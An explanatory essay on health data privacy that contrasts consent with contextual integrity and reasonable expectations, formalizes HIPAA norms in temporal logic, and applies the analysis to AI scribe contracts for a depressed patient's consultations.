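# Contextual integrity and reasonable expectations as standards for health data privacy

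## Why is consent not enough to protect health data?

Contextual integrity and reasonable expectations are two standards for judging whether a use of health data respects the privacy of the people it describes. They compete with, and sometimes supplement, the simpler rule that a use is acceptable if the person agreed to it. That rule can be inadequate when information reaches people the patient never spoke to. Suppose a patient, hoping to get better, tells only her family doctor that she has been depressed for months. The doctor writes a note and refers her to a psychiatrist, who reads it before the first appointment. An insurer sees the diagnosis on the bill. A year later, a university researcher receives the note along with several hundred thousand others, and a software company uses the same batch to train a program that flags patients at risk of depression.

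### Direct care and secondary use

The psychiatrist's reading of the note is direct care, the use of a patient's information to treat that patient. The researcher and the software company are making secondary use of it, which means use for any other purpose. When an English family doctor (GP) refers someone to a specialist, nobody asks the patient to sign anything, because the law treats her consent as implied. According to *Sharing patient data* (2017), a seminar report from the National Data Guardian, England's official adviser on patient confidentiality, patients appear to have accepted this arrangement, and nobody had challenged it in court. Secondary use of identifiable records needs a stronger legal basis, such as explicit consent, authority from a statute or an overriding public interest.

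Institutions draw the line between care and other uses of health data in different places. The Health Research Authority, which approves research in England's National Health Service (NHS), counts a local audit of treatment quality as direct care, but not a financial audit. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)197* (2025), the text of the European Union's Health Data Space law, defines "primary use" to include reimbursement as well as care. Whether an insurer may properly hold a diagnosis therefore depends on the purpose. Paying the psychiatrist counts as primary use, but raising the patient's premium does not. The law also forbids anyone who obtains records through its permit system to use them to raise premiums, make hiring decisions or advertise.

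Genetics further blurs the boundary between direct care and secondary use. Laboratories interpret a rare gene variant by comparing many patients who carry it, so a clinician who shares one patient's result may be helping that patient, or mostly helping others. Alison Hall of the PHG Foundation, a health-policy think tank, told the National Data Guardian's seminar that this uncertainty was hindering sharing that would have made patients' own care safer. Some organisations blur the boundary on purpose, because direct care is not subject to many of the checks on secondary use. Nicola Byrne, a later holder of the Guardian's office, said in Local Government Lawyer's *National Data Guardian stresses need to be straight with people* that "calling something 'direct care' does not make it so". She was objecting to attempts to pass off population health management (the analysis of whole groups' records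 to plan services) as direct care.

Software that learns from data has multiplied the secondary uses of health records. A doctor treating depression needs one patient's record, but a program that predicts depression may need hundreds of thousands, most of them from people who will not benefit directly. *Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts* (2025), an interview study, reports that algorithms find patterns in large data sets that human readers miss, and that some people therefore see a moral obligation to use the records for research. The holder of a record can also supply it again to train other models. The European law allows access to records for training, testing and evaluating algorithms, provided that the research serves public health or the quality and safety of care.

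Such systems also give companies access to patient records. *NHS England admits it hid Palantir's access to patient data* (Stan, 2026) reported that NHS England, which runs the English health service, had failed to disclose in its paperwork that staff of Palantir, an American data company, could see identifiable patient data on a national platform. The government's Health Bill would pool more data by creating a single record for each person in England (PoliticsHome, *The single patient record must have trust built into it*, 2026), and data pooled for care is convenient for other purposes too.

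### Secrecy, access and control

The simplest way to protect the patient's note would be to stop it moving. This follows from the account of privacy as secrecy, on which information is private as long as other people do not have it. On that account, the patient lost some privacy by talking to her doctor and more when the psychiatrist read the note, so she gave up privacy in exchange for treatment. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) traces the common talk of trading privacy for security or convenience to this account. People who talk that way assume that privacy means stopping the flow of information, which is any passage of information from one party to another.

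Medical care requires patients to share information, and doctors promise confidentiality so that they will. Nissenbaum points out that patients who fear their information will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors, switch doctors or avoid care, risking their own health and other people's. According to The News International's *Psychiatric patients refuse NHS treatment after therapy details added to medical records* (2026), one man stopped managing his heart condition after a cardiac nurse received details of the intrusive sexual thoughts that came with his obsessive compulsive disorder. One case does not show how common this reaction is, but here the harm occurred even though the recipient was a health professional.

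A less strict account defines privacy as limited access, meaning that some people may have the information as long as others cannot get it. This suits a hospital better because it lets carers share information, but it is hard to decide who should have access. EconoTimes' *Patient Therapy Notes Reached More Than 100,000 NHS Workers* (2026), which retells an investigation by The Guardian, reports that notes from one patient's psychotherapy sessions went into a record that more than 100,000 staff could open. All of them worked for the health service, but hardly any can have had a reason to read about her therapy. A defender of limited access can answer that only the people treating her should have access. That is sensible, but it makes their role in her care decisive and the mere fact of access less important.

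The same weakness appears outside medicine. Alexandra Prégent's *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology* (2025) criticizes contextual integrity (CI) but credits it with explaining a distinction that the access and control accounts of privacy seem unable to explain. Ten people who glance into a shopper's trolley on ten different days are doing something different from one company that records and stores the contents every time.

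The idea that privacy is control, meaning a person's power to decide who learns what about her, has shaped most privacy law. It appeals in medicine, where patients also decide on their own treatment. It also lets consent make acceptable what would otherwise be a violation. *Murky Consent* (Solove, 2024) quotes the philosopher Heidi Hurd's remark that consent "turns a trespass into a dinner party". But control does not fit health care exactly. Nissenbaum argues that the aims of health care can justify telling public health officials about a patient's communicable disease against the patient's wishes, and few people would call that a breach of privacy.

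Patients also do not literally control their health data. In England, each GP practice is the legal controller of its patients' records, as the doctor Sana Ali explains in *Data sovereignty and stewardship* (2026), and the partners who run the practice decide what to share. Patients can usually only accept or refuse what someone else proposes.

### Notice and consent

That chance commonly takes the form of notice and consent, in which an organisation describes what it will do with the data and the person agrees or goes elsewhere. American companies adopted the practice on their websites in the late 1990s as a form of self-regulation. In 1998 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, endorsed it, reasoning that a site could give notice by posting its practices and a visitor could choose by clicking a box. The Commission then pursued companies that broke their posted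 promises, and in 1999 Congress passed a law requiring financial institutions to give notice and a right to opt out. This American version, which Solove calls notice and choice, treats silence as agreement.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a stricter standard for consent, which must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous". A box the company has ticked in advance does not qualify. Consent is also only one of six legal grounds for processing personal data, so a European hospital does not have to rely on it to treat someone.

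Consent gives people little protection if they do not read what they are agreeing to, and few do. Solove cites an estimate that reading every relevant privacy notice would take more than 200 hours a year. Of every thousand people shopping for software, one or two opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. Requiring a click on "I agree" beside the terms raised readership by 1 per cent. These studies looked at shoppers, and patients may well take more care over a psychiatric record than over a software licence. Solove thinks shorter notices help less than hoped, because a notice brief enough to read is too vague to describe what will happen to the data.

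Low refusal rates in clinics are hard to interpret. *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* (2025), a paper on software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes, cites a California evaluation at Kaiser Permanente, a large health system. Fewer than one patient in 200 refused when staff used a standard procedure such as a sign or a spoken explanation. The rest may have approved, but they may also have missed the sign or felt awkward about refusing a doctor who was about to examine them, and the refusal rate doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

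Refusing consent is harder in medicine than in a shop. *Legal protection of personal health information in medical AI applications in China* (2026) argues that patients' consent to medical AI is closer to passive acceptance, because providers typically bundle their uses of the data into one privacy policy and patients can hardly do without the service.

Even a patient who reads every word of the terms and is free to say no has to judge uses that nobody has thought of yet. The software company that trained its program on the depressed patient's note, for example, may not have existed when she saw her doctor. Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, argues that this is the fundamental flaw in the consent model and that clearer policies will not fix it, because the model depends on people understanding every relevant fact when they agree. *Legal protection of personal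 health information in medical AI applications in China* notes that with medical AI, patients often cannot know when they sign who will use their information, which models it will support or what later purposes it will serve.

Researchers could ask patients for consent again for each new use of their data. *Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts* reports that this takes a great deal of time and money, and that the data set shrinks and loses quality when people do not renew their consent. These problems have led to interest in broad consent, a single agreement to a wide range of future research. But broad consent brings back the original problem, since the patient is agreeing to something that nobody can yet describe. The literature review *Ethical issues raised by artificial intelligence and big data in population health* (2025) notes that AI and big data can offer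 too few moments for consent or too many.

Patients are not asked to consent to many secondary uses of their health data. *Biomedical data repositories require governance for artificial intelligence/machine learning applications* (2025) explains that research reusing existing records in the United States is sometimes exempt from both consent and ethics review, particularly if the records are de-identified, meaning that they lack names and other identifying details. The main American health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, does not restrict the disclosure of such records. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (2026) warns that someone could still identify patients by matching several data sets, and notes that the GDPR, by contrast, covers any patient data that someone could reasonably re-identify.

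Consent alone gives no way to distinguish a study of drug side effects from the sale of a patient list if patients were not asked about either. If consent were the only standard, both would be privacy violations.

### Two other standards

Solove argued in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2012) that lawmakers were asking individual choice "to do work beyond its capabilities". He would still keep consent, because if officials settled every permitted use in advance, they would take away a freedom that some people value, including those who gladly trade their data for discounts. He later proposed treating most privacy consent as "murky", a weak licence that regulators can set aside and that comes with four duties for the organisation, including a duty not to thwart people's reasonable expectations. Nissenbaum instead looks to the norms of each social setting to limit what a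 collector may gather and pass on.

Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information. A flow is appropriate when it conforms to the legitimate norms of its context, a social sphere such as health care or education. To apply the theory, an analyst specifies the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the condition under which it is sent. The patient's consent is one of many possible conditions.

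The reasonable-expectations standard is based on how a reasonable person in the affected person's position could expect their information to be handled. English courts use it to decide whether a duty of confidence arises, and Solove would use it to limit what an organisation may do even when the person has consented.

Contextual integrity is a theory of norms, while the reasonable-expectations standard tests what affected people may expect. The two can give different answers when patients have never heard of an established practice. Participants at the National Data Guardian's seminar learned that clinicians consider it standard practice to have clerical staff overseas type up dictated letters about patients, and that this may surprise patients.

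## How does contextual integrity describe a flow of health data?

### Where the theory came from

Contextual integrity was developed to address surveillance in public places. People often object when a company or a government systematically records what they do in plain view, but older accounts of privacy give them little ground for complaint because they had kept nothing secret. In *At the Intersection of Ethics and Technology*, Nissenbaum (2016) dates this "problem of privacy in public" to 1997 and the theory developed in response to 2004. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), Nissenbaum discussed shopper cards, closed-circuit television and biometrics, and proposed judging the gathering and spread of information by the norms of the setting.

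Nissenbaum's 2004 article built on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea of "spheres of justice". Walzer held that a society should distribute different goods by different criteria, depending on what each good means to its members. Medical care should go to people who need it, for example, while luxuries can go to whoever pays. Injustice arises when people use an advantage in one sphere to gain an advantage in another, as when a rich patient pays to jump the queue for a transplant. Walzer called this kind of domination tyranny. Nissenbaum applied similar reasoning to information. A patient gives her doctor private facts on terms that suit medicine, and those terms do not carry over to an employer or an advertiser. The article therefore called public surveillance unjust and even tyrannical.

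This early version had two kinds of norm. Norms of appropriateness determined which information suited a setting, and norms of distribution determined how it could travel. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, Zimmer (2005) gives the example that it is appropriate for a patient to tell a doctor about his physical condition but not his salary. Nissenbaum later dropped the division. She explains in a short essay, *Privacy in Context*, that attempts to write the theory in formal logic had shown that both kinds of norm worked in the same way, so a single norm could cover what the information was and how it moved.

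The 2010 book of the same title applied the theory to workplaces, schools, families and health care. In it Nissenbaum argued that dividing information into public and private obscures more than it clarifies. By 2019 Nissenbaum had condensed the theory into four theses:

1. Privacy is the appropriate flow of personal information.
2. Flows are appropriate when they conform to the informational norms of their context, meaning its written or unwritten rules about who may pass what information to whom, about whom and on what terms.
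3. A complete norm specifies five parameters.
4. The legitimacy of a norm depends on the interests it affects, on ethical and political values, and on the purposes of the context.

Each thesis builds on the one before, so a reader can accept the early ones without accepting the later ones. For instance, a lawyer might agree that privacy means appropriate flow but still think that only consent makes a flow appropriate.

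### What counts as a context

A context has its own roles, activities, norms, purposes and values. In health care, the roles include patient, physician, nurse, receptionist and bookkeeper, and the activities include examinations and blood tests. In her essay, Nissenbaum imagines a visitor from outer space who reports home on everything people do in a hospital but leaves out the aim of relieving illness, so the audience can't make sense of the report. *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2024) defines a contextual purpose as an explanation of why the context exists in society.

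People in the same context can disagree about its purposes. In health care, some put preventing disease ahead of curing it, and some think doctors should steer patients while others think doctors should follow whatever path the patient chooses. Nissenbaum conceded in 2019 that her earlier work had not emphasized purposes enough, and she now regards them as the essence of a context.

A context is also different from a place. A patient buying flowers in the hospital shop is acting as a customer, and a nurse who calls her at home the next day is providing health care.

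The meaning of "context" became a political question in 2012, when the Obama White House published a Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights. One of its seven principles called for companies to handle data in ways "consistent with the context in which consumers provide the data". Privacy campaigners and Google both welcomed the document. In *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, Nissenbaum (2015) suspected that they agreed only because they interpreted "context" differently. She compared four interpretations from the policy debate (technology platform, industry sector, business model and social domain) and concluded that only social domain would protect privacy more than existing practice did.

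A platform is a poor guide to which norms apply because people use the same technology in many parts of life. A clinic may text a patient her test results and her sister may text her about dinner, but norms for text messages in general would suit neither exchange.

Defining context by business model has a worse problem, because the company would set the standard for judging its own conduct. Nissenbaum grants that an online shop needs a customer's address to deliver a parcel. But if the company's purposes define the context, nothing limits how long it keeps the address or who else receives it. Similarly, a symptom-tracking company that makes its money from advertising could claim that selling people's symptom data is consistent with its context.

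Defining context as industry sector comes closest to what Nissenbaum wants, because American law already has separate rules for health and finance, and health care is a sector in the ordinary sense of the word. Her concern is that respecting context would then mean following norms that an industry has developed by and for itself, and those norms need not serve patients.

### The five parameters

The depressed patient's referral shows all five parameters. Her family doctor is the sender, the psychiatrist is the recipient, the patient is the data subject, the diagnosis is the information type, and the transmission principle is "in confidence".

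The sender and the recipient matter because of the roles in which they act. A psychiatrist is one kind of recipient when reading the note to treat the patient, and another when reading it for a research project or as the patient's curious neighbour. Organisations, such as insurers and records companies, can also be senders or recipients. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) calls contextual integrity a "semantic theory" because an analyst has to describe people and data in terms that mean something within the context.

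The data subject in health care is usually the patient, although a genetic test also reveals information about the patient's relatives. Information types include symptoms, diagnoses, prescriptions and insurance forms. Nissenbaum prefers such specific types to a simple division between sensitive and ordinary data, because a patient's drug allergies and her account of a miscarriage are both medical but should be handled differently.

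The transmission principle is the condition under which information passes, and Nissenbaum compares it to a sluicegate. Information may pass in confidence, with consent, for payment or because the law requires it, as when doctors report certain infections. It may also pass reciprocally, as it tends to between friends, but a patient who describes her depression does not expect her doctor to confide in return.

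Suppose the family doctor sells the same diagnosis to a marketing firm. Nissenbaum's 2016 lecture slides similarly contrast a doctor who uses health information to treat a patient with one who sells it to drug companies for marketing. Selling the diagnosis changes both the recipient and the transmission principle, so this case does not show whether either change alone would violate contextual integrity. The examples below start from the original referral and change one parameter at a time.

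| Parameter changed | New flow | Why it breaks the norms of medical care |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The patient's employer tells the psychiatrist the diagnosis, in confidence | Employers have no role in referring staff for treatment without their knowledge |
| Recipient | The family doctor tells the patient's employer, in confidence | The employer is not treating her |
| Data subject | The family doctor sends the diagnosis of a different patient | The psychiatrist is not treating that person |
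| Information type | The family doctor sends details of the patient's salary | The psychiatrist does not need them to treat her |
| Transmission principle | The family doctor sells the diagnosis to the psychiatrist | Doctors may not trade in their patients' information |

The last row is the hardest to explain with an account of privacy based on access. The psychiatrist is entitled to the diagnosis and learns no more by paying for it, yet most patients would object to the payment.

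Writers count the parameters differently. Nissenbaum's 2015 article groups the sender, recipient and subject as "actors", which gives three parameters, while some applied studies count the context as another. Nissenbaum also allows analysts to leave a parameter unstated when the setting makes it obvious. For example, the rules of a hospital's access system need not state that the data subject is a patient.

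A more serious dispute is whether five parameters are enough. Anupam Datta, a computer scientist who worked with Nissenbaum on the formal version of the theory, has urged her to add a sixth parameter for use. Information can be put to a new use without being passed to anyone, as when a hospital starts searching its own psychiatric records for people who might donate money. Nissenbaum's example is a company that cannot easily obtain another company's data, so it buys that company. One can reply that the patient gave her information on condition that the hospital used it for her care, so the new use breaks the transmission principle of the original flow. This reply works only if the condition was clear from the start. By 2019 Nissenbaum was "increasingly persuaded" that the theory might need the extra parameter.

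### Consent in biobanks

In this scheme, consent is a transmission principle under which information passes if someone agrees. The person who agrees may not be the data subject, as when a parent consents for a child. A norm can also make consent necessary without making it sufficient. Nissenbaum argues in a 2015 article that people who define privacy as control over information mistake one aspect of the right for the whole right.

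Clinical biobanks, which store patients' tissue, blood and related records for future research, show how much consent leaves undecided. *Context-Relative Norms Determine the Appropriate Type of Consent in Clinical Biobanks* (Indrakusuma, Kalkman and colleagues, 2020) begins with a conflict between two European texts. A passage in the GDPR lets people consent to whole areas of research when nobody can yet specify the studies, but official guidelines on the law advise researchers to seek further consent as each stage becomes known. Biobank organisations objected that repeated requests would tire participants and so bias the samples.

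The researchers used the parameters to identify the norms that already governed biobanks. Several were entrenched, meaning established in the context before the new practice arrived. Patients give samples and data to a research team, and the laboratories that help the team may process the material only as agreed. The team collects only what its scientific aims justify, stores the data under a code and lets participants withdraw. A newer but widely supported norm is that biobanks should share data with other researchers, provided those researchers have an approved study plan, sign a legal agreement and do not pass the data on.

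The study found no settled norm about who those other researchers may be. In an American survey, 308 biobank participants rated sharing with researchers in their own country "extremely acceptable" but sharing with foreign researchers or companies only "moderately acceptable". In a European diabetes study, 86.8 per cent of participants supported sharing with researchers worldwide and 56.5 per cent supported sharing with companies. All of these people had already joined a research project, so patients in general may well be warier. They had also all given broad consent, but many still cared who received the data.

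There was no settled norm about the type of consent either. Under blanket consent, a patient agrees once to any future research. Broad consent adds an ethics committee, which checks that later studies stay within the biobank's scope. Under specific consent, researchers ask again for each study. Dynamic consent keeps participants informed and lets them opt in or out over time. Tiered consent lets patients choose from a set of options at the start, such as which diseases their data may be used to study.

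Indrakusuma and colleagues recommend choosing among these types according to the biobank. They suggest that broad consent and international sharing may be justified for a rare disease, because each country has few patients. For people with mental illness, who may be vulnerable, a biobank could ask for specific consent once it knows the study and the recipient. These suggestions are plausible, but the researchers could not derive them from existing norms, because none existed. They based them on judgements about each biobank's aims and patients, and they want ethics committees to check the reasoning.

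### Entrenched norms and presumptive violations

If an entrenched norm exists, the analyst begins by presuming in its favour. The norm may come from a statute, a professional code or custom. People know without a law that a doctor's receptionist should not discuss a patient's diagnosis at a party, and they often notice such a norm only when a breach surprises or angers them.

A flow that breaks an entrenched norm is at first only a presumptive violation (Nissenbaum's term is "prima facie") of contextual integrity. Suppose a hospital replaces its paper charts with an electronic record that doctors at other hospitals can open. The information types and data subjects stay the same, but there are many more recipients, so the analyst notes a presumptive violation. The change may still be good, because a doctor in a distant emergency department can now see that an unconscious patient is allergic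 to penicillin. The analyst therefore compares the old flow with the new one and may conclude that the new one is better.

Nissenbaum does not condemn every violation, because many new flows benefit people and a theory that always favoured existing practice could never be used to criticise it. The essay calls a violation "a warning signal" that gives people reason to investigate a change without committing them to reject it.

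The presumption needs a defence, since an old practice is not necessarily a good one. Nissenbaum argues that an entrenched norm usually represents a compromise a society has already reached among many interests. She acknowledges critical theorists' reply that practices often survive because they suit powerful people. Medicine gives some support to both sides. The duty of confidentiality has protected patients for centuries, but doctors also had a long custom of keeping patients from seeing their own records.

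The presumption gives no guidance when a flow is so new that no norm covers it. Nissenbaum observes in a 2015 article that explicit norms cover only a fraction of the possible flows in daily life, and that many technologies cause alarm by enabling flows that were previously impossible.

### Norms in formal logic

Checking millions of disclosures by computer requires norms in a more exact form than "doctors keep their patients' secrets". Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006), in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, a paper that Nissenbaum co-wrote, expressed them in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happened earlier and what must happen later. The model represents life in a context as a sequence of messages between people in various roles. Slightly simplified, the condition that the messages in a context c must meet is:

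```
□ ∀ p₁, p₂, q, m, t :
    incontext(p₁, c) ∧ send(p₁, p₂, m) ∧ contains(m, q, t)
        → (⋁ φ⁺) ∧ (⋀ φ⁻)
```

The symbol □ means "at every moment", ∀ means "for all", ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "if the part before this is true, the part after it must be". The letter p₁ stands for the sender, p₂ for the recipient, q for the data subject, m for the message and t for the information type. Each φ⁺ is a positive norm, which permits a flow, and ⋁ means that at least one of them must hold. Each φ⁻ is a negative norm, which restricts flows, and ⋀ means that all of them must hold. In words, whenever someone in the context sends a message containing information about a person, at least one norm must permit the message, and the message must satisfy every restriction.

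The norms themselves have these forms:

```
Positive:  inrole(p₁, r₁) ∧ inrole(p₂, r₂) ∧ inrole(q, r) ∧ (t ∈ T) ∧ ψ
Negative:  inrole(p₁, r₁) ∧ inrole(p₂, r₂) ∧ inrole(q, r) ∧ (t ∈ T) → ψ
```

Here inrole(p₁, r₁) means that the sender acts in the role r₁, such as doctor, and the next two terms assign roles to the recipient and the data subject. t ∈ T means that the information belongs to the category T, such as blood test results. ψ is the transmission principle, so the formula includes all five parameters. A flow satisfies a positive norm only if it matches the specified roles and category and meets the condition ψ. It satisfies a negative norm if it meets ψ or does not match the specified roles and category.

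This structure makes the model stricter than Nissenbaum's prose. The model requires a positive norm to permit each flow, so it forbids any flow that no norm covers. In Nissenbaum's 2019 article, a flow is appropriate if it conforms to the norms "or at least" does not contravene them. The difference matters most for new uses of health data, which existing norms may not cover.

The American health privacy law HIPAA contains norms of both kinds. Its privacy rule binds "covered entities", mainly health care providers and insurers. Datta, Blocki and colleagues, in *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, classify section 164.506(c)(2) as a positive norm, because it allows a covered entity to disclose health information for treatment by a health care provider. Section 164.508(a)(2) is a negative norm, under which a covered entity may disclose psychotherapy notes only with the patient's authorization,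 apart from a few exceptions. Without the exceptions, one can write this clause as:

```
inrole(p₁, covered-entity) ∧ inrole(q, patient) ∧ (t ∈ psychotherapy-notes)
    → ◆ authorize(q, p₁, p₂)
```

The symbol ◆ means "at some time in the past", and authorize(q, p₁, p₂) means that the patient authorized the covered entity to send the notes to the recipient. The formula doesn't specify a role for the recipient, because the clause applies to any recipient.

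Suppose the psychiatrist's clinic wants to send the depressed patient's psychotherapy notes to her family doctor, who is also treating her. The treatment clause permits the disclosure, so a positive norm holds. But the clinic is a covered entity and the information is psychotherapy notes, so the part before the arrow is true. If the patient has never authorized the disclosure, the part after the arrow is false and the clinic would break the rule. The US health department's guidance *Does the HIPAA Privacy Rule permit a covered entity to disclose psychotherapy notes* confirms that authorization is generally required even when the recipient is another health care provider.

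If the clinic sends only the diagnosis, the result changes because HIPAA does not class a diagnosis as psychotherapy notes. The part before the arrow is then false, so the flow automatically satisfies the negative norm, and the treatment clause permits it. If the clinic sells the diagnosis to a marketing firm, the flow still satisfies the negative norm, but the treatment clause does not permit it. The clinic would need another positive norm, such as one that permits the sale with the patient's written authorization.

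A rule that uses ◆ can make a permission last too long. Once the patient has signed, "she authorized this at some time in the past" remains true forever, even if she revokes the authorization, as HIPAA allows. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (2011) uses the operator S, for "since", which can solve this problem. The expression α S β means that β was true at some point and α has been true since then. Replacing the part after the arrow with "not revoked S authorized" makes the permission last only until the patient withdraws it.

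Other clauses require future actions. If a patient is in a coma, a hospital may list her in its directory without asking her, but it must give her the chance to object once that becomes practicable. The rule sets no deadline, so a computer checking the hospital's log may be unable to tell whether the hospital has broken the rule or has not yet complied.

Datta and colleagues report a formal version of HIPAA's entire privacy rule, and *Report on the NSF Workshop on Formal Methods for Security* (2016) describes the work as the first complete formalization of the rule's disclosure clauses. The team also wrote an algorithm that checks a log of disclosures against the rule. It handled logs of realistic size, but the logs were simulated.

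Some conditions are easy to write in logic but hard to check. *GoldCoin* (2024), which uses a similar notation, adds a term for purpose, so a rule can allow a doctor to send blood test results to another doctor for "treatment planning". A log can show that the results were sent, but not necessarily why. Another HIPAA clause lets a covered entity alert the police to a death if it suspects a crime, but a hospital's log does not record what its staff suspected. The algorithm marks such conditions as unknown and leaves them for a human auditor.

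## When may a new health data flow override an old norm?

A program that checks a hospital's log can find a disclosure that broke a rule, but it cannot determine whether the rule was worth keeping. Contextual integrity leaves that judgement to people, who start to make it once they find a presumptive violation. The normative part of the theory gives them a sequence of steps to follow and three kinds of consideration to weigh.

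### The decision procedure

In the 2010 book, Nissenbaum laid out the procedure in nine steps. Slightly simplified, they are:

1. Describe the new practice as a set of information flows.
2. Identify the context at a familiar level, such as health care, and any narrower context inside it, such as a teaching hospital.
3. Identify the data subjects, senders and recipients.
4. Identify the transmission principles.
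5. Find the entrenched norms that apply and note where the new practice departs from them.
6. Make a first assessment. A departure counts as a presumptive violation.
7. Ask what harm the practice might do and how it might affect autonomy, freedom, power, justice, equality and democracy.
8. Ask how it affects the values, goals and ends of the context, and reconsider the moral and political findings in that light.
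9. Recommend for or against the practice.

Information types have no step of their own in this list, so the analyst has to record them when describing the flows. Steps 1 to 6 are mostly fact-finding, such as establishing who receives a clinic's records now and who received them before. Steps 7 and 8 need moral judgement. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025), the law professor Diamantis notes that many of the theory's supporters in computer science and law stop before these steps, once they have identified the context and its norms. An analyst who stops there will treat every departure as a violation and oppose useful changes along with harmful ones.

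Nissenbaum has since loosened the procedure. The 2010 version compares a new practice with an established one, but Nissenbaum conceded in 2019 that many new practices have no reasonable predecessor. In those cases, the analyst can describe the flow using all five parameters and go straight to the evaluation. Nissenbaum's lecture slides from November 2025 shorten the procedure to describing the flow, looking for the relevant norm and checking whether the flow conforms to it. Nissenbaum calls for ethical evaluation when a practice challenges a norm or when the norm is unclear, contested or missing.

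### Three layers of evaluation

Nissenbaum's fourth thesis gives three layers of evaluation: interests, general moral and political values, and the purposes and values of the context. Step 7 of the 2010 procedure covers the first two, and step 8 covers the third.

An analyst assesses interests by working out who gains and who loses, whether materially, as with money or health, or less tangibly, as with a shift in power. Nissenbaum gives examples of people who might want patients' records, such as employers looking for candidates with the best health prospects, marketers looking for customers for a new drug, and dating site users looking for the most robust partners. Patients risk discrimination, embarrassment and fewer job opportunities. If the analyst only added up interests, the patients could lose, because the many employers and marketers might gain more in total.

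Comparing total costs with total benefits leaves out some general moral and political values. One is fairness, which Nissenbaum connects to how costs and benefits are distributed. If patients bear the risk of a leak while a drug company takes the profit, the flow may be unfair even though the total benefit exceeds the total cost. Other values are autonomy, equal treatment, civil liberties and democracy. These values can conflict, as when one pattern of flow gives people more freedom and another keeps them safer.

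Nissenbaum uses the purposes and values of the context to settle such conflicts, and says this layer of analysis sets her theory apart from many others. For health care in the United States, she suggests that the purposes might include curing and preventing disease, repairing injuries and minimizing pain. The values include patient autonomy, frugality, equal access and non-discrimination. Whether freedom or safety should take priority then depends on the facts and the context's purposes.

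Nissenbaum's main example is a patient who lies to her doctor or stays away because she fears who will see her records. This damages the patient's health and may put other people at risk, so lax access to records defeats the purpose of health care, whatever employers and marketers gain from it. Nissenbaum makes a similar argument about the secret ballot, which protects voters from retaliation and also protects democracy, because elections depend on people voting as they wish.

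The argument implies that everyone has an interest in each patient's privacy, but it depends on patients knowing or suspecting who has access. If a marketer buys a woman's diagnosis and she never finds out, the sale gives her no reason to avoid her doctor. An analyst who objects to the sale would have to rely mainly on the woman's other interests and on general values such as fairness, or argue that such secrets tend to come out.

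Contextual purposes can also count against a patient's wishes, as when doctors must report certain diseases. Nissenbaum argues that reporting is acceptable because it supports the values of health care itself, rejecting the usual defence that other people's interests outweigh the patient's. That defence could also justify telling employers about a patient's illness if they gained enough. But reporting might deter some people from getting tested, so by Nissenbaum's reasoning the case for a reporting rule depends on whether it prevents more disease than it causes to go undetected.

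The result also depends on which purposes the analyst assigns to health care. Prégent points out that American health care runs largely on a free-market model, so someone could argue that its dominant values are efficient diagnosis and getting drugs to market quickly. An analyst who adopted those values would be more likely to approve of sharing records with drug companies. Prégent also finds it unclear whether the analyst should use the values a context actually has or the ones it ought to have. Nissenbaum's lists seem closer to the second.

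### Working through an AI scribe

Suppose the depressed patient returns to her family doctor, whose clinic has started using an AI scribe, a program that records the consultation and drafts the doctor's note. The clinic is choosing between two contracts with the vendor, the company that runs the program. Under the deletion contract, the vendor destroys the recording as soon as the doctor has corrected and signed the note. Under the training contract, the vendor keeps the recording and uses it to train its models. The clinic's analyst begins by describing the flows:

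| Parameter | Doctor types the note | Deletion contract | Training contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Patient | Patient and doctor, through the microphone | Patient and doctor, through the microphone |
| Recipient | Doctor | Doctor and vendor | Doctor and vendor, including the staff who build its models |
| Data subject | Patient and anyone she mentions | Patient and anyone she mentions | Patient and anyone she mentions |
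| Information type | What she tells the doctor | Everything both of them say, in their own voices | Everything both of them say, in their own voices |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, for her care | In confidence, for her care, until the doctor signs | For her care and for the vendor's products, with no end date |

The table leaves out the steps where the vendor returns the draft to the doctor and the doctor files the signed note. The draft contains little that the doctor did not hear in the room, and filing the note is an old flow.

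The context is mental health care, where people generally expect fewer recipients and stricter conditions than in the rest of health care. The main entrenched norm is that a patient speaks to her doctor in confidence. Medicine also customarily lets helpers, such as the typists who transcribe dictated letters, handle the information they need. The scribe resembles a typist, but a typist hears only the doctor's summary, while the vendor's computers receive the patient's own account, including the pauses, the remark about her husband's drinking and whatever the doctor would have left out. Both contracts therefore depart from the norm and count as presumptive violations. An analyst who saw the software as a tool, like a word processor, might disagree about the deletion contract, but the training contract lets the vendor use the recording for its own purposes.

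The analyst first considers how the deletion contract affects each party's interests. If the program works well, the doctor types less and can look at the patient more, and the note may be more complete. The patient risks a leak during the short time the recording exists, and an error in the draft that the doctor fails to catch. The vendor earns a fee. The analyst then considers general values. Respect for the patient's autonomy means the clinic must tell her about the microphone and let her refuse it without losing her appointment. Fairness means the program should not make more mistakes with some patients' accents than with others'.

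The next consideration is the purpose of the consultation, which is to treat her depression. A fuller note helps with that, unless the microphone makes her say less. She might leave out how much she has been drinking, and the note would then lack information that matters most for her treatment. A patient can agree to the recording and still hold back, so the low refusal rate that Kaiser Permanente found does not settle whether the microphone has this effect. The clinic could compare what patients disclose with and without the scribe. If they disclose about as much as before, the evaluation favours the deletion contract, and the clinic may depart from the old norm.

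The training contract, by contrast, seems to distribute burdens and benefits unfairly. The vendor gains much more, because it gets material for a product that it can sell to other clinics, and future patients may get more accurate notes. The patient herself gains little, since the vendor no longer needs the recording for her note. She bears the risk of a leak for as long as the vendor keeps the recording, and removing her name would give limited protection, because people who know her could recognize her voice or the events she describes. The contract also shifts power towards a company that she never chose and cannot easily check.

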